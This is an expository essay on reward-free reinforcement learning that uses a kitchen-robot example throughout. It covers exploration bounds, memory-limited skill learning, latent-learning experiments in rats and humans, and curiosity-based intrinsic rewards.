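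The simplest theories describe each combination of state and action by a list of d numbers, or features, such as how full the pan is and how hot the hob is. In a linear Markov decision process (linear MDP), the probability of each next state and the reward are both weighted sums of the features. The learner knows the features but not the weights. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that prepares the learner for every such reward in about d³H⁶/ε² trials, however many states there are. The algorithm rewards the learner for visiting combinations of features about which the learner is still uncertain.

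Under this assumption, not knowing the goal adds almost nothing to the number of trials a learner needs. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) reduces the number needed without a known reward to about d²H⁵/ε², and proves that in the worst case even a learner that knows the reward needs about d²H²/ε². Both grow as d², so there is no equivalent of the extra factor of S, though the different powers of H leave room for some gap. This is consistent with the earlier result. A world of separate states counts as linear if each pair of state and action has its own feature, but d then equals SA and the bound grows as S²A², which is more than a learner needs in such a world, with or without a known goal. The assumption also restricts the possible goals, because the reward must be a weighted sum of the features and can't depend on details they leave out.

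Zhang, Zhou and Gu (2021), in *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, removed that limit by making a different assumption about how the world works. In their linear-mixture model, the robot starts with d candidate models of the kitchen, and the truth is a weighted blend of them. The robot only has to find the weights, and the reward can take any form. Their best algorithm needs about H⁴d(H + d)/ε² trials, or 150 million with 20 candidate models, ten steps and ε = 0.2. A robot that treated a million states as unrelated would need on the order of 10¹⁶, even if the rules never changed during a trial. Other researchers have found nearly optimal algorithms for learning with a given reward under the mixture assumption. Zhang, Zhou and Gu proved that any reward-free algorithm needs at least H²d/ε² trials, but this is too far below their upper bound to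 determine exactly how many extra trials are needed when the goal is unknown.

Exploring without a reward can also take far more trials. S. Wang and colleagues considered a weaker assumption, that only the optimal value function is linear in the features. This function gives the total reward the learner can expect if it takes a particular action now and acts perfectly afterwards. The features then help to describe which actions are worth taking, but may not describe how the world works. Wang and colleagues proved that a learner without a reward can need on the order of 2^H trials, even in a world without chance. That is about a thousand trials for H = 10 and about 10¹⁵ for H = 50.

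The example resembles a building in which every room has two doors and no two routes lead to the same room. Only one of the roughly 2^H final doors leads to a vault, where one of two buttons opens a safe. While the robot explores, nothing distinguishes one route from another, so it will probably never see the vault unless it tries a large share of the routes. The reward function it receives later is enough to identify the route but not the right button, so a robot that hasn't seen the vault has to guess and will be wrong half the time.

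Wang and colleagues cite an earlier result that a robot given the reward from the start needs only a polynomial number of trials in such a building, because it can use the rewards it meets on the way, combined with the features, to work out which doors are worth trying. Here, knowing the goal makes an otherwise infeasible task feasible. This comparison covers only worlds without chance, and the corresponding question about a known reward in worlds with chance was still open when they wrote. They also show that the difficulty disappears if the robot has a simulator in which it can try any action in any room without walking there first.

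If the robot starts with features or candidate models that capture how the kitchen works, it can explore efficiently for goals it hasn't been told about yet. Features that capture only what is valuable are of little use until the robot learns what the family values.

### What worst cases leave out

In a worst-case comparison, the informed learner also faces the hardest possible task, in which it has to search the whole kitchen because the reward might depend on any part of it. Real tasks are usually narrower. If cooking involved only ten of the toy kitchen's 100 states, and the robot knew which ten, the formula for a known reward would give 1 million trials instead of 10 million. A robot exploring without a goal would still have to cover all 100 states. Li and colleagues observe that most methods that use a reward concentrate on the parts of the environment that matter for the task. Steier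 describes bounds for individual problems that can be far smaller than the worst case when the best policy is clearly better than the alternatives. Knowing the goal may therefore save more trials in an ordinary kitchen than a worst-case comparison suggests, provided the robot already understands enough to tell which states matter.

The theorems can also make exploration without a goal look harder than it is. A robot in a kitchen is unlikely to face anything like a row of gambling machines with almost equal odds, and a family is unlikely to search the robot's records for their weakest spot. Engineers can come close to such a search, however, because they often adjust a reward function, look at the resulting behaviour and adjust it again, which Jin and colleagues give as a reason for studying the problem. If the engineers keep reusing the same records, each new reward depends on what those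 records produced last time. The guarantee for a hidden goal then no longer applies, and the engineers need the stronger one, which requires more data by a factor of S.

Other assumptions are harder to satisfy outside a computer. One is that somebody resets the kitchen after every trial, so a toaster that the robot dismantles is whole again for the next one. Another is that the robot can see the complete state, which a designer has already defined. If that definition leaves out which jar holds the sugar, no amount of exploration will prepare the robot to bake. The results for large worlds also assume that the features have the stated form. Steier warns that applying a linear bound to features that a deep neural network has learned can produce misleading confidence. Most of the machines in experiments on curiosity and play use such networks.

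Finally, the learner in the basic theorems keeps a count for every combination of state, action, next state and step. That is 400,000 counts in the toy kitchen and about 44 trillion in one with 20 switches. The proofs limit how many trials the robot may run but not how much it may remember, so it never has to discard knowledge useful for one job to make room for knowledge useful for another.

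## What a learner with limited capacity can keep

A real robot can't remember everything it sees, so it has to decide which facts and skills are worth the space.

### Learning just enough

In Arumugam and Van Roy's *Deciding What to Learn* (2021), the agent chooses a learning target, which is information that doesn't fully describe the environment but is enough to guide good decisions. Researchers usually make the best possible policy the target. In a follow-up, *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (2021), Arumugam and Van Roy compare that choice to trying to learn perfect Go on a mobile phone, where the designer might sensibly settle for much weaker play. An agent that tries to identify its whole environment may need an infinite number of bits, a problem they call "the curse of curiosity."

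A bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The rate-distortion function, which comes from the theory of data compression, gives the fewest bits about the environment that an agent needs if it can tolerate an expected loss of D:

R(D) = min I(environment; action), over all ways of choosing actions with expected loss ≤ D

Here I is mutual information, which measures how closely the agent's choice of action depends on what the environment is like. Suppose the oven has nine settings, each equally likely to be the best one for bread. To bake a perfect loaf, the robot needs log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. If the family doesn't mind bread baked one setting too hot or too cold, the robot only has to choose between settings 2, 5 and 8, which takes about 1.6 bits. If it always uses setting 5, it needs none. A higher tolerance can never increase the number of bits the robot needs, because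 every policy that meets a strict limit also meets a looser one.

Arumugam and Van Roy's agent recalculates its target as it learns. It chooses the target that minimises the number of bits required plus the expected squared loss multiplied by β, a weight set by the designer. When β is close to zero, the agent acts at random, and when β is very large, it aims only for the best action. They tested the agent on simulated rows of gambling machines with unknown payouts and compared it with Thompson sampling, a standard method that tries each machine with the probability, given the results so far, that it is the best one. At some values of β, the agent settled on a good enough machine sooner than it could have found the best. At some higher values, it found the best machine more efficiently than Thompson sampling did. They suggest that if the tolerated loss is smaller than the gap between the best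 machine and the second best, the easier target still identifies the best one.

A kitchen is harder because actions there have delayed consequences. For such problems, Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version in which the agent learns a simplified world model. If the agent can acquire only R bits, the bound on its total loss over K trials has two parts. The first grows with √(KR) and covers the reward lost while learning. The second is proportional to K, because an agent that acts on a simplified model may keep making the same mistakes indefinitely.

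In all these versions, the loss is the reward that the agent gives up by not acting optimally. Somebody has to supply a reward function before the agent can work out which facts it can ignore, so the method is a form of goal-directed guidance. It helps measure how much memory an agent can save by having a goal, but the robot couldn't use it during a month without a task.

A robot without a task could try to minimise prediction error. In *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning*, Wen, Precup and colleagues (2025) study an agent that tracks several changing quantities through noisy readings but can retain only a fixed number of bits about what it has observed. When the quantities are independent, each bit the agent uses for one of them removes three quarters of the squared error that better memory could eliminate. Suppose that this removable error is 16 for the oven's temperature and 1 for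 the fridge's. Using one bit for the oven leaves a total of 4 + 1 = 5, while using it for the fridge leaves 16 + 0.25 = 16.25. The oven should get the first two bits, which reduce its removable error to 1, the same as the fridge's.

This ranking uses no reward, but it depends on the units. If the fridge's thermometer reported in tenths of a degree, its squared errors would be 100 times as large, and the first bit should go to the fridge. Wen and colleagues point out that a designer can give some errors more weight than others by rescaling the quantities. The choice of scales sets these priorities even if the designer doesn't think about them.

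### A thousand facts about a kitchen

A hypothetical kitchen has 1,000 independent yes-or-no facts, such as whether the left-hand jar holds sugar, each equally likely to be true or false. Any job depends on ten of them, and the robot earns a point for each of the ten it gets right. A robot that guesses every time would average five points.

| What the robot knows about its goal | Bits needed for a perfect score | Best average score with 50 bits |
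|---|---|---|
| The exact job | 10 | 10 |
| One of five jobs with no facts in common | 50 | 10 |
| Nothing | 1,000 | about 6.3 |

If the robot knows its job and the family will accept an average of nine points, it could remember eight facts and guess the other two, using eight bits. The theoretical minimum is about 5.3 bits. A slightly unreliable record of all ten facts can take less memory than a perfect record of eight, although coding methods only approach the minimum when storing many facts together.

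With five possible jobs, the robot needs 50 bits if no two jobs depend on the same fact. If all five depended on the same five facts and each had five more of its own, it would need only 30. These figures leave out the memory for listing which facts matter for each job. If the lists follow no pattern, each takes about 78 bits, which brings the total for each job to about 88. With 12 such jobs, the robot would need less memory to store all 1,000 facts without lists.

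A robot that could be given any job can use 50 bits to store 50 of the 1,000 facts, but on average only 0.5 of the ten facts its job requires will be among them. It will score about 5.25 out of ten, barely better than guessing. A very efficient code that stores a little information about each of the 1,000 facts could raise the score to about 6.3. A robot that knew its job in advance could score ten with only 10 bits.

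A longer list of possible jobs therefore affects memory and exploration differently. When somebody has fixed the goal in advance, the number of trials depends only on the logarithm of the list's length. But each additional job can add ten bits to the memory the robot needs, until it is storing everything.

Facts about real kitchens aren't independent, however. If the family keeps its jars in alphabetical order, one rule can replace dozens of separate facts. The burden of staying ready for many goals, which Millidge describes, therefore depends on how regular the world is as well as on how much the goals have in common.

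### Keeping skills instead of facts

The robot could also fill its memory with ready-to-use skills. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, observes that with unlimited computation, an agent could work out the best policy for every possible reward in advance. But even the toy kitchen, with its 100 states and four actions, has 4¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) possible policies, each assigning an action to every state. The robot has to choose a tiny fraction of them without knowing which it will need.

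One popular approach is to choose skills that are easy to tell apart. *Diversity is All You Need* (2018), an earlier paper by Eysenbach and others, describes a method in which the agent receives a random label z, follows a policy for that label, and tries to visit states from which an observer could infer the label. The observer can tell the label from the robot's position if it goes to the sink for one label and the fridge for another, but not if it stands in the middle of the room for both. The method needs no reward from a task and maximises the mutual information I(s; z), the average number of bits that a visited state s reveals about the label.

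Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which skills this objective selects. They represent each policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with later time counting for less. With three states, these shares are three numbers that add up to one, so every policy is a point in a triangle. A robot may not be able to reach every point, but if it can reach two, it can also reach any point on the line between them, for example by tossing a weighted coin before each trial to choose between the two policies. The reachable points form a solid shape with flat sides, called a polytope.

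If the reward depends only on the state, a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of these shares, so some corner of the polytope always gives the highest average. Each corner is also the best one for some reward function. A robot that stored a policy for every corner would therefore have a best policy for any such reward.

Suppose the robot divides its time between the sink, the hob and its charger. It must spend at least 20% of its time charging to keep going, and a safety limit stops it from spending more than 40%. The polytope has four corners:

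| Policy | Sink | Hob | Charger | Distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink, with little charging | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.80 bits |
| Hob, with little charging | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0.80 bits |
| Sink, with long charging | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.75 bits |
| Hob, with long charging | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0.75 bits |

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Mutual information equals the average distance between the chosen skills and their average behaviour, so the method favours policies far from that behaviour. In this example, it uses the two policies with little charging, half the time each. Their average is 40% at the sink, 40% at the hob and 20% at the charger. Both long-charging policies are slightly closer to that average than those two, so adding either would lower the mutual information. Eysenbach and colleagues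 also found that the objective selected only two skills in one of their simulated three-state environments, but three in others.

### Many goals without a skill

Now suppose the family wants the robot to watch the front door, which the robot can see only from the charger. The best policy would watch the door 40% of the time, but each of the robot's two skills watches it 20% of the time. More labels wouldn't help, because the robot would maximise the objective by using them for copies of the skills it already has.

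Eysenbach and colleagues proved that this limitation is general. Every skill that the objective selects is optimal for some reward, but there are normally at most as many distinct skills as states. This limit follows from the requirement that all the selected skills be equally far from the average. With S states, the average has S − 1 free numbers, and the common distance is one more unknown. Each skill adds an equation that these S unknowns must satisfy, so S skills are enough to determine them all, and another skill could fit only by coincidence. Yet the polytope can have as many as Aˢ corners, where A is the number of actions. In a world the size of the toy kitchen, the robot might learn 100 skills and miss nearly all of 10⁶⁰ potentially optimal policies.

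A different objective avoids this limitation and can find every corner without being given a goal. In *Task Adaptation from Skills*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) replaced the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which takes account of how far apart the states are. Their algorithm learns one skill at a time, placing each as far as possible from anything the robot could achieve by mixing the skills it already has. They proved that this finds a new corner every time until none are left. In the three-state example, four skills would be enough. But the algorithm needs one skill for every corner, so in the toy kitchen the robot might have to store 10⁶⁰ of them. It also needs a sensible measure of the distance between states, which Yang and colleagues say may require strong prior knowledge.

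A world model can be much more compact. If the rules of the toy kitchen don't change, 40,000 probabilities describe it completely, and the robot can wait to plan until it is given a goal. But a complete model of the kitchen with 20 switches would still be too big to store. The robot would have to store an approximation, and it would again need some way to decide which errors matter in order to choose a good one.

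### The best place to start

A robot without a finished policy for its job may still be able to learn one quickly. Eysenbach and colleagues assumed that after its month without a task, the robot starts from some pattern of behaviour, receives a reward function and adapts. They defined a penalty with two parts, which are how far the robot's reward after adapting falls short of the best possible and how far its behaviour has moved from the starting pattern. The second part can represent the effort of learning or the risk of overfitting to a few noisy rewards. They then asked which starting pattern minimises this penalty if an adversary chooses the reward function.

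The best start is the average behaviour of the skills that maximise mutual information. The robot follows it by picking a skill at random for each trial, using the probabilities it learned. This start keeps the distance to the furthest policy as small as possible. In the three-state example, no policy is more than 0.80 bits from the average. If the robot started by dividing its time equally between the three places, the furthest policies would be 0.86 bits away. If it started with the sink skill alone, the distance to the hob skill would be infinite, because the robot would never visit the hob.

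This guarantee assumes that the robot can move directly from one distribution of states to another, without first learning how each change to its policy affects where it spends its time. A real robot would have to explore to learn this, and Eysenbach and colleagues describe their model as somewhat unrealistic. Their analysis also gives every skill its own parameters, whereas practical systems usually train a single network for all skills.

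Yang and colleagues object that most practical methods start from one of the learned skills rather than from the average. The distance from the new task to the nearest skill then matters more, so it helps if the skills are spread out. Maximising mutual information doesn't guarantee that they are. When several corners are equally far from the average, two sets of skills can have the same mutual information even though one set contains two nearly identical skills.

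Preparing for the worst possible reward may also be too cautious. Ollivier considers the average performance of an agent that must summarise any task in a short code, and so must treat some different tasks as the same. The best policy for each code is optimal for the average of the rewards that share it. Which rewards should share a code depends on how likely each is, so the designer has to make assumptions about future tasks. Ollivier found that if the reward in each state is independent random noise, the best codes are nearly the same as those learned by VISR, an existing mutual-information method that wasn't designed to maximise performance on later tasks. For an agent with limited capacity, choosing skills for their variety can therefore amount to preparing for a very broad range of goals, though not for every range equally well.

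The results of Eysenbach and colleagues imply that a robot with room for 100 skills can prepare without knowing its job, and that under their model of adaptation no other starting point protects it better against the worst job. But they also imply that the same skills leave out the best policy for a vast number of possible jobs, so the robot will often have more to learn when the family returns. If it had known the job all along, it could have filled its memory with what that job required.

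## Rats and people who learn without a reward

In the 1920s, psychologists began letting rats wander through a maze that contained no reward, then giving them a reason to get through it quickly, to see whether the wandering had helped. Several leading theories implied that it wouldn't. Edward Thorndike and Clark Hull held that an animal learns a response only when it is reinforced, meaning that a reward follows it. Edward Tolman thought that rats learn the layout of a place simply by moving around in it, and that rewards affect whether they use what they know. Psychologists call this latent learning because it doesn't show in an animal's behaviour until the animal has a use for it.

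### A sudden drop in errors

In 1929, H. C. Blodgett ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group always found food in the box at the end. The second group first found food there on the third day, and the third group on the seventh. Croake's Spanish-language review, *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento* (1973), reports that the rats without food entered as many dead ends on the seventh day as on the first. Once they found food, they almost immediately made nearly as few errors as the rats that had found it every day.

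Tolman and C. H. Honzik published a similar comparison in 1930. One group of hungry rats always found food, one never did, and a third found it only from the eleventh day. According to the UCF Pressbooks textbook *Psych in Real Life*, the third group made about 16 wrong turns per run before the food appeared and about five on the twelfth day. The rats that never found food stayed above 15. Ormrod (2008) adds that both groups that started without food had improved somewhat before any appeared, and that the third group later did better than the rats fed from the start.

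By the twelfth day, the late-fed rats had eaten in the maze only once, but they improved faster after that meal on the eleventh day than the always-fed rats had after the first day. If food only strengthened the turns that led to it, both groups should have improved equally gradually. One meal can teach a rat that the last box is worth reaching, but not which way to turn at each junction before it. Tolman concluded that the late-fed rats already knew the way.

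The comparison has weaknesses. Tolman and Honzik assembled their three groups from two separate experiments. In *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, Philip Jensen (1957) points out that designs like Blodgett's also lack a proper control group, since fed and unfed rats can differ in their drive and handling as well as in what they have learned. The rats were also hungry throughout, so they may have been looking for food in the maze before they ever found any. If so, the goal they later pursued could have guided them from the first day.

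### Rewards the experimenters didn't intend

Behaviourists, who explained learning through observable stimuli, responses and rewards, had an explanation for these results. Robert Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, examined 48 introductory psychology textbooks and found errors in some of them, including the claims that the experiments prove beyond doubt that reinforcement is unnecessary and that behavioural theories can't account for them. Tolman's own position is also disputed, as Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, rejects the common view that Tolman's 1948 article on mental maps in rats and people renounced behaviourism.

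Paul Meehl and Kenneth MacCorquodale offered the behaviourist explanation that Philip Jensen considers the most satisfactory. They supposed that even without food, something mildly rewarding makes the habit of taking the correct path slightly stronger than the habit of entering a dead end. In Hull's theory, the tendency to act on a habit is the habit's strength multiplied by the strength of the drive behind it. If the habit strengths are 0.30 for the correct turn and 0.25 for the wrong one, a drive of 1 produces a difference of only 0.05, and the rat's behaviour looks almost random. If a meal then makes the maze arouse an appetite and raises the drive to 4, the difference becomes 0.20 and errors fall sharply. In this explanation, the rat needs no mental map, and the meal reduces errors without teaching it anything about the route.

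Under this explanation, the rats did learn something useful before they found food, but other rewards taught them. In 1951, MacCorquodale and Meehl let hungry rats explore a copy of Blodgett's maze with no food or water in it. The rats came to avoid the dead ends, and MacCorquodale and Meehl concluded that getting out of a dead end had been the reward. Being picked up could be another reward, because a rat that is always picked up in the last box might come to prefer that box.

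Other experimenters had already tried to rule out rewards of this kind. In 1940, C. E. Buxton let rats explore a maze of 12 junctions for three nights. He put them in and took them out at various points, so that no single place was linked with release, and fed them in their home cages by day. Then he let each hungry rat eat a few bites in the food box and put it at the start of the maze. The rats that had explored could find their way back to the food.

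In 1949, J. P. Seward used a simpler maze, shaped like a T with a distinctive box at the end of each arm. His rats explored it for half an hour on each of three days. On the fourth day, they explored for a few more minutes and then waited. Seward then placed each rat directly in one of the boxes, where it found food, and moved it to the start. Most went to the correct arm. Rats that had received the same treatment but hadn't explored the maze did no better than chance. A dislike of dead ends can't explain this result, because both arms ended in a box and the food could have been in either. When Seward removed either the cues inside the maze or the view of the room outside, the explorers' performance fell to chance, so they seem to have needed both kinds of cue to recognise where they had eaten.

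Philip Jensen's experiments give less support to the idea that rats learn a map. In the first, 21 hungry rats spent six hours either exploring a maze with dead ends or in a smaller maze, and the explorers later found food with less wandering. The second experiment repeated this with another 21 rats but blocked off the dead ends during exploration, and the explorers had no advantage. They also had none in the third, in which 50 rats used a maze of linked hexagons with many routes and no dead ends. Jensen inferred that exploration had mainly taught the rats to avoid dead ends, which they had grown tired of. But finding no difference among 21 rats is weak evidence. All his rats had also sometimes found food in the small maze beforehand, so they too may have been searching for it.

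No experiment can rule out that exploring is its own reward, since a rat that got nothing out of exploring might not explore. A behaviourist can therefore keep the principle that learning requires reinforcement. But a reward for exploring is an intrinsic reward, of the kind an engineer might give the kitchen robot, and it doesn't depend on where the food will be. If Seward's rats learned because of this reward, their learning was driven by a preference that didn't depend on the later task.

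### Food that a full rat walks past

A better test of learning before the goal exists uses rats that don't yet need what they find. The experimenter lets them eat and drink as much as they want, then runs them through a maze with food at one end and water at the other, and later makes them hungry or thirsty to see which way they go. The robot would face the same test if it passed the sugar jar every day for a month and then needed sugar to bake.

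Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt tried this in 1940 with a Y-shaped maze. If a rat had preferred the food side, they made it thirsty, and if it had preferred the water side, they made it hungry, so that its old preference would lead it the wrong way. The rats chose correctly more often than chance, but when Spence and Lippitt reversed the needs the next day, the rats failed to switch sides. Meehl and MacCorquodale gave sated rats 40 runs in a T-shaped maze with an extra turn at each end, and those rats did switch. H. H. Kendler found no such effect with 12 rats in 1947. Neither did I. M. Maltzman, who placed a cage-mate beyond the food and water, which may have interested the rats more.

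Croake sorts the research into four designs, following an earlier review by Donald Thistlethwaite, and lists the successes and failures of each.

| Before the test | At the test | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rats run through a maze with little or no food | Food appears | 6 | 2 |
| Rats explore an empty maze freely | Food appears | 9 | 2 |
| Sated rats pass food or water | The rats are hungry or thirsty | 6 | 2 |
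| Hungry or thirsty rats pass something they don't currently need | The need changes | 6 | 11 |

Some studies don't fit neatly in the lists. One of the nine successes with free exploration was not statistically significant. One of the six successes listed under sated rats was MacCorquodale and Meehl's experiment with hungry rats in an empty maze. An experiment by E. L. Walker appears as both a success and a failure in the last row. Croake, who ran one of the successful experiments himself, offers explanations for most of the failures, such as the use of dry food instead of Blodgett's wet mash. These explanations may be right, but he proposed many of them after the results were known. Free exploration has the most consistent record. Philip Jensen, writing in 1957, also trusted it most and called the results from the last two designs highly contradictory.

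The many failures in the last row suggest that a strong present goal can interfere with learning for a different one. Thirsty rats that passed food on the way to water often couldn't find the food when they became hungry. Croake thinks they were too preoccupied with water to notice the food, but Walker's results suggest that some had noticed it. Walker trained thirsty rats for ten days in a maze with water on one side and food on the other, until they chose water 95% of the time. He then removed the water and kept running the thirsty rats for a week, until they chose each side half the time. When he made them hungry, a significant number went to the food. They had apparently learned where it was, but their habit of going to the water would have hidden this. Whether the problem is inattention or habit, a learner with a pressing goal may have trouble switching to another.

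Rats can also use what they learn by exploring to avoid harm. Croake let rats explore a maze, gave them electric shocks in a copy of one of its end boxes, and found that most then ran to the opposite end. In a similar experiment, 53 of 80 rats fled in the right direction, compared with the 40 expected by chance. The rats used their knowledge of the layout for a purpose that arose only after they had learned it. Neural networks have failed to do this in some comparable tests.

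These experiments don't show what an animal without preferences would learn. A rat enters the maze inclined to investigate openings and corners, and it may notice food even when it is full because evolution has made food important to rats. The later goals in these experiments were food, water and safety, which rats have always needed. The rats were like a robot whose designer knew it would do housework but not which job. Not every animal learns this way, either. In 1965, J. P. James and A. B. Woodruff gave 65 earthworms unrewarded experience of a runway and a maze, and found no sign that it helped them once a reward was available.

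### People with nothing to study for

Experimenters can vary people's goals just by changing the instructions. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), 382 adults played an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn, a player chose a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked and found out whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined which food they liked. In the next, they differed in two features, but only one mattered. In the hardest learnable family, both features mattered. In the fourth family, food preferences were random, so players could not learn to predict them.

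Each player made 15 compulsory guesses about each family, then 250 guesses about families of their choice, and received $1 regardless of performance. Ten and colleagues told 196 players to learn as much as they could about all four families because a test would follow. They told the other 186 only to choose as they liked.

| | No test mentioned | Expecting a test |
|---|---|---|
| Share of choices, easiest family | 33% | 21% |
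| Share of choices, random family | 23% | 37% |
| Mastered at least two families | 120 of 186 | 146 of 196 |
| Mastered all three learnable families | 52 of 186 | 88 of 196 |
| Average accuracy at the end | 76% | 79% |

The players who expected a test learned more, and 45% mastered everything that could be mastered, compared with 28% of the others. But they also chose the random family more than a third of the time. Players who fell short tended to have chosen families that were too hard for them if they expected a test, and too easy if they didn't. The goal therefore helped overall but led players to misdirect some of their effort, perhaps because the instructions named all four families. It was also a very broad goal, closer to learning a whole subject than to completing one particular task.

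Ten and colleagues then asked what rule would predict the players' choices. Their model gives each family a score:

score = w₁ × recent accuracy + w₂ × learning progress

Recent accuracy covers the player's last 15 guesses about the family, and learning progress is the change in accuracy between the earlier and later parts of those 15. A player who rises from 50% to 90% has made 40 points of progress. On the random family, accuracy stays around 50%, so progress averages zero. The model predicts players will usually choose families with high scores. The weights w₁ and w₂ can differ between players, and a negative w₁ means the player tends to choose families where their recent accuracy is low.

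The model with both terms predicted choices better than either single-term model or a model of random choice, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. It was the best of the four for 71% of the players who expected a test and 74% of those who didn't. This is good evidence that recent progress affects what people choose, but not that most people seek it. Players' weights on progress varied widely and averaged only slightly above zero in both groups, which implies that many were negative.

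Among players whose choices depended mainly on their progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought low accuracy. Players who sought low accuracy kept returning to the random family, where they could never improve. However, Ten and colleagues didn't assign the strategies, so the players who followed progress may have been better learners for other reasons.

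Other experiments also find that learning progress influences what people explore. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, let adults move between environments containing noisy but learnable sequences. People were more likely to stay where they were making progress, and they chose where to go next based partly on how much progress they expected and partly on how new the place looked. Four-year-olds show a similar pattern. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, had 102 children guess where cartoon characters were hiding and let them switch characters whenever they liked. The children favoured characters that were newer to them and offered more progress, and those with a stronger interest in progress learned better.

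Researchers haven't settled what people are tracking. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue that the usual formula can make a learner explore poorly, and that the size of a change should count whichever direction it takes. A sudden fall in accuracy, for example, may mean that the rules have changed and there is something new to learn. They call for experiments that could distinguish the competing definitions. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) found that the effort people expected to spend didn't affect how curious they were. If curiosity reflected progress per minute, we might expect people to be less curious about answers that take longer to reach.

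### Making things that lead to more things

Empowerment is harder to study in people, because most laboratory tasks offer a few fixed options that people can't add to. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) used the game *Little Alchemy 2*, in which players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine elements two at a time. Fire and earth make lava, for instance, which the player can then use in further combinations. The game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of its 259,560 possible combinations produce anything. The researchers analysed more than four million attempts by 29,493 people who were playing for their own amusement.

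Brändle and colleagues defined an element's empowerment as the number of other elements it can help make. This is simpler than the usual measure in bits, but like that measure, it tracks how many outcomes an action makes possible. Combining life with clay makes a human, which leads to 83 more elements, while combining life with space makes an alien, which leads to one. Since players can't see these numbers, they trained neural networks to estimate, from the meanings of the elements' names, which combinations would work and what they would make. For each choice, they compared the combination the player tried with a random one that was also available.

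Players preferred combinations with high estimated empowerment, and this preference predicted their choices better (coefficient 0.38) than a preference for elements they had seldom used (0.22). A tendency to reuse recent elements had a much larger effect, partly because the game leaves them on the screen, but the effect of empowerment remained when the analysis controlled for this tendency. Players were also more likely to keep playing after they had made something empowering.

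Much of this could reflect a simpler wish to find combinations that work, since a failed combination provides no empowerment. When Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with other successful ones, and failures with failures, empowerment still had an effect, but its coefficient fell to 0.08. Goals may also play a role. Someone who wants to collect as many elements as possible has good reason to make a human before an alien, and so does someone who wants to make a particular element and doesn't yet know how. We can't tell from the choices alone whether people seek empowerment for its own sake or as a means to a goal.

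A further experiment shows how much the players relied on what they already knew. Brändle and colleagues built two smaller versions of the game with identical rules for what combines with what, and paid people for each new element in both. One version kept the familiar names and pictures, while the other had scrambled pictures and nonsense names such as "vode" and "froint". The 97 players of the familiar version again favoured empowering combinations. The 98 players of the scrambled version didn't, and mainly chose elements they had used less often. They also gave up sooner, after an average of 159 attempts instead of 466, and found 28 elements instead of 89.

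Empowerment seems to have guided people only when they could guess what their actions would make possible. A kitchen robot in its first hour would be more like the players who saw nonsense names. It might have to start with novelty, which requires only a count of what it has already tried, until it understood the kitchen well enough for empowerment to be much help.

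## Machines driven only by curiosity, novelty or empowerment

A machine has only the drives and knowledge that its designer supplies, whereas experimenters cannot remove a rat's interest in corners or an adult's knowledge of clay. Researchers can therefore give a machine one drive, withhold every other reward and see what it learns to do. Whichever drive they choose, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the machine's policy to increase its intrinsic reward, so what the machine practises depends on the formula for that reward.

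### Three formulas for curiosity

The simplest curiosity reward is the size of the learner's mistake. The learner compares the prediction of its world model, f, with what happens:

reward = ‖ f(x, a) − φ(x′) ‖²

Here x is the current camera image, a is the action and x′ is the next image. The function φ reduces an image to a short list of numbers, its features, and the formula adds up the squared errors in predicting the next image's features. A kitchen robot that presses the toaster's lever for the first time may fail to predict the glow, and so get a large reward. After a dozen presses it can predict the glow, so the reward shrinks and the robot can get more by trying something else.

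The choice of features to predict makes a big difference. A robot that tries to predict every pixel may make most of its errors on details such as reflections in the sink. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) found that raw pixels worked badly in every environment where features were compared, while inverse-dynamics features and random features did well. Inverse-dynamics features come from a network trained to infer which action came between two successive images. This training encourages the network to keep information about what the action affected and discard the rest. Random features come from an untrained network. They lose some information, but they never change, so the reward for a given event changes only when the world model improves.

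A second formula uses several world models. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) uses the diversity of their predictions as the reward, measured as the variance of what the models predict for the same action. The models start out different and come to agree where they have seen enough data. The formula doesn't include the outcome, so a robot can calculate the reward before it acts. In *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) point out that many curiosity methods produce a signal only after the learner has reached something uncertain, and describe a later method that plans how to reach it.

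The third formula rewards learning progress, which is the model's earlier error minus its present error. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) uses the logarithm of the error, so halving a small error earns as much reward as halving a large one.

Suppose the robot is learning about three objects, each of which gives a reading of 0 or 10. The fridge light and the toaster always give 10, and an untuned television gives 0 or 10 at random. The robot predicts each reading by averaging the predictions of its three models.

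| | Fridge light | Toaster | Television |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three models' predictions | 10, 10, 10 | 4, 7, 10 | 5, 5, 5 |
| Squared error last week | 0 | 16 | 25 |
| Reward for error today | 0 | 9 | 25 |
| Reward for disagreement | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Reward for progress (without logarithms) | 0 | 7 | 0 |

A robot driven by disagreement or progress goes to the toaster, where it still has something to learn, while one driven by prediction error goes to the television, even though it can learn nothing there.

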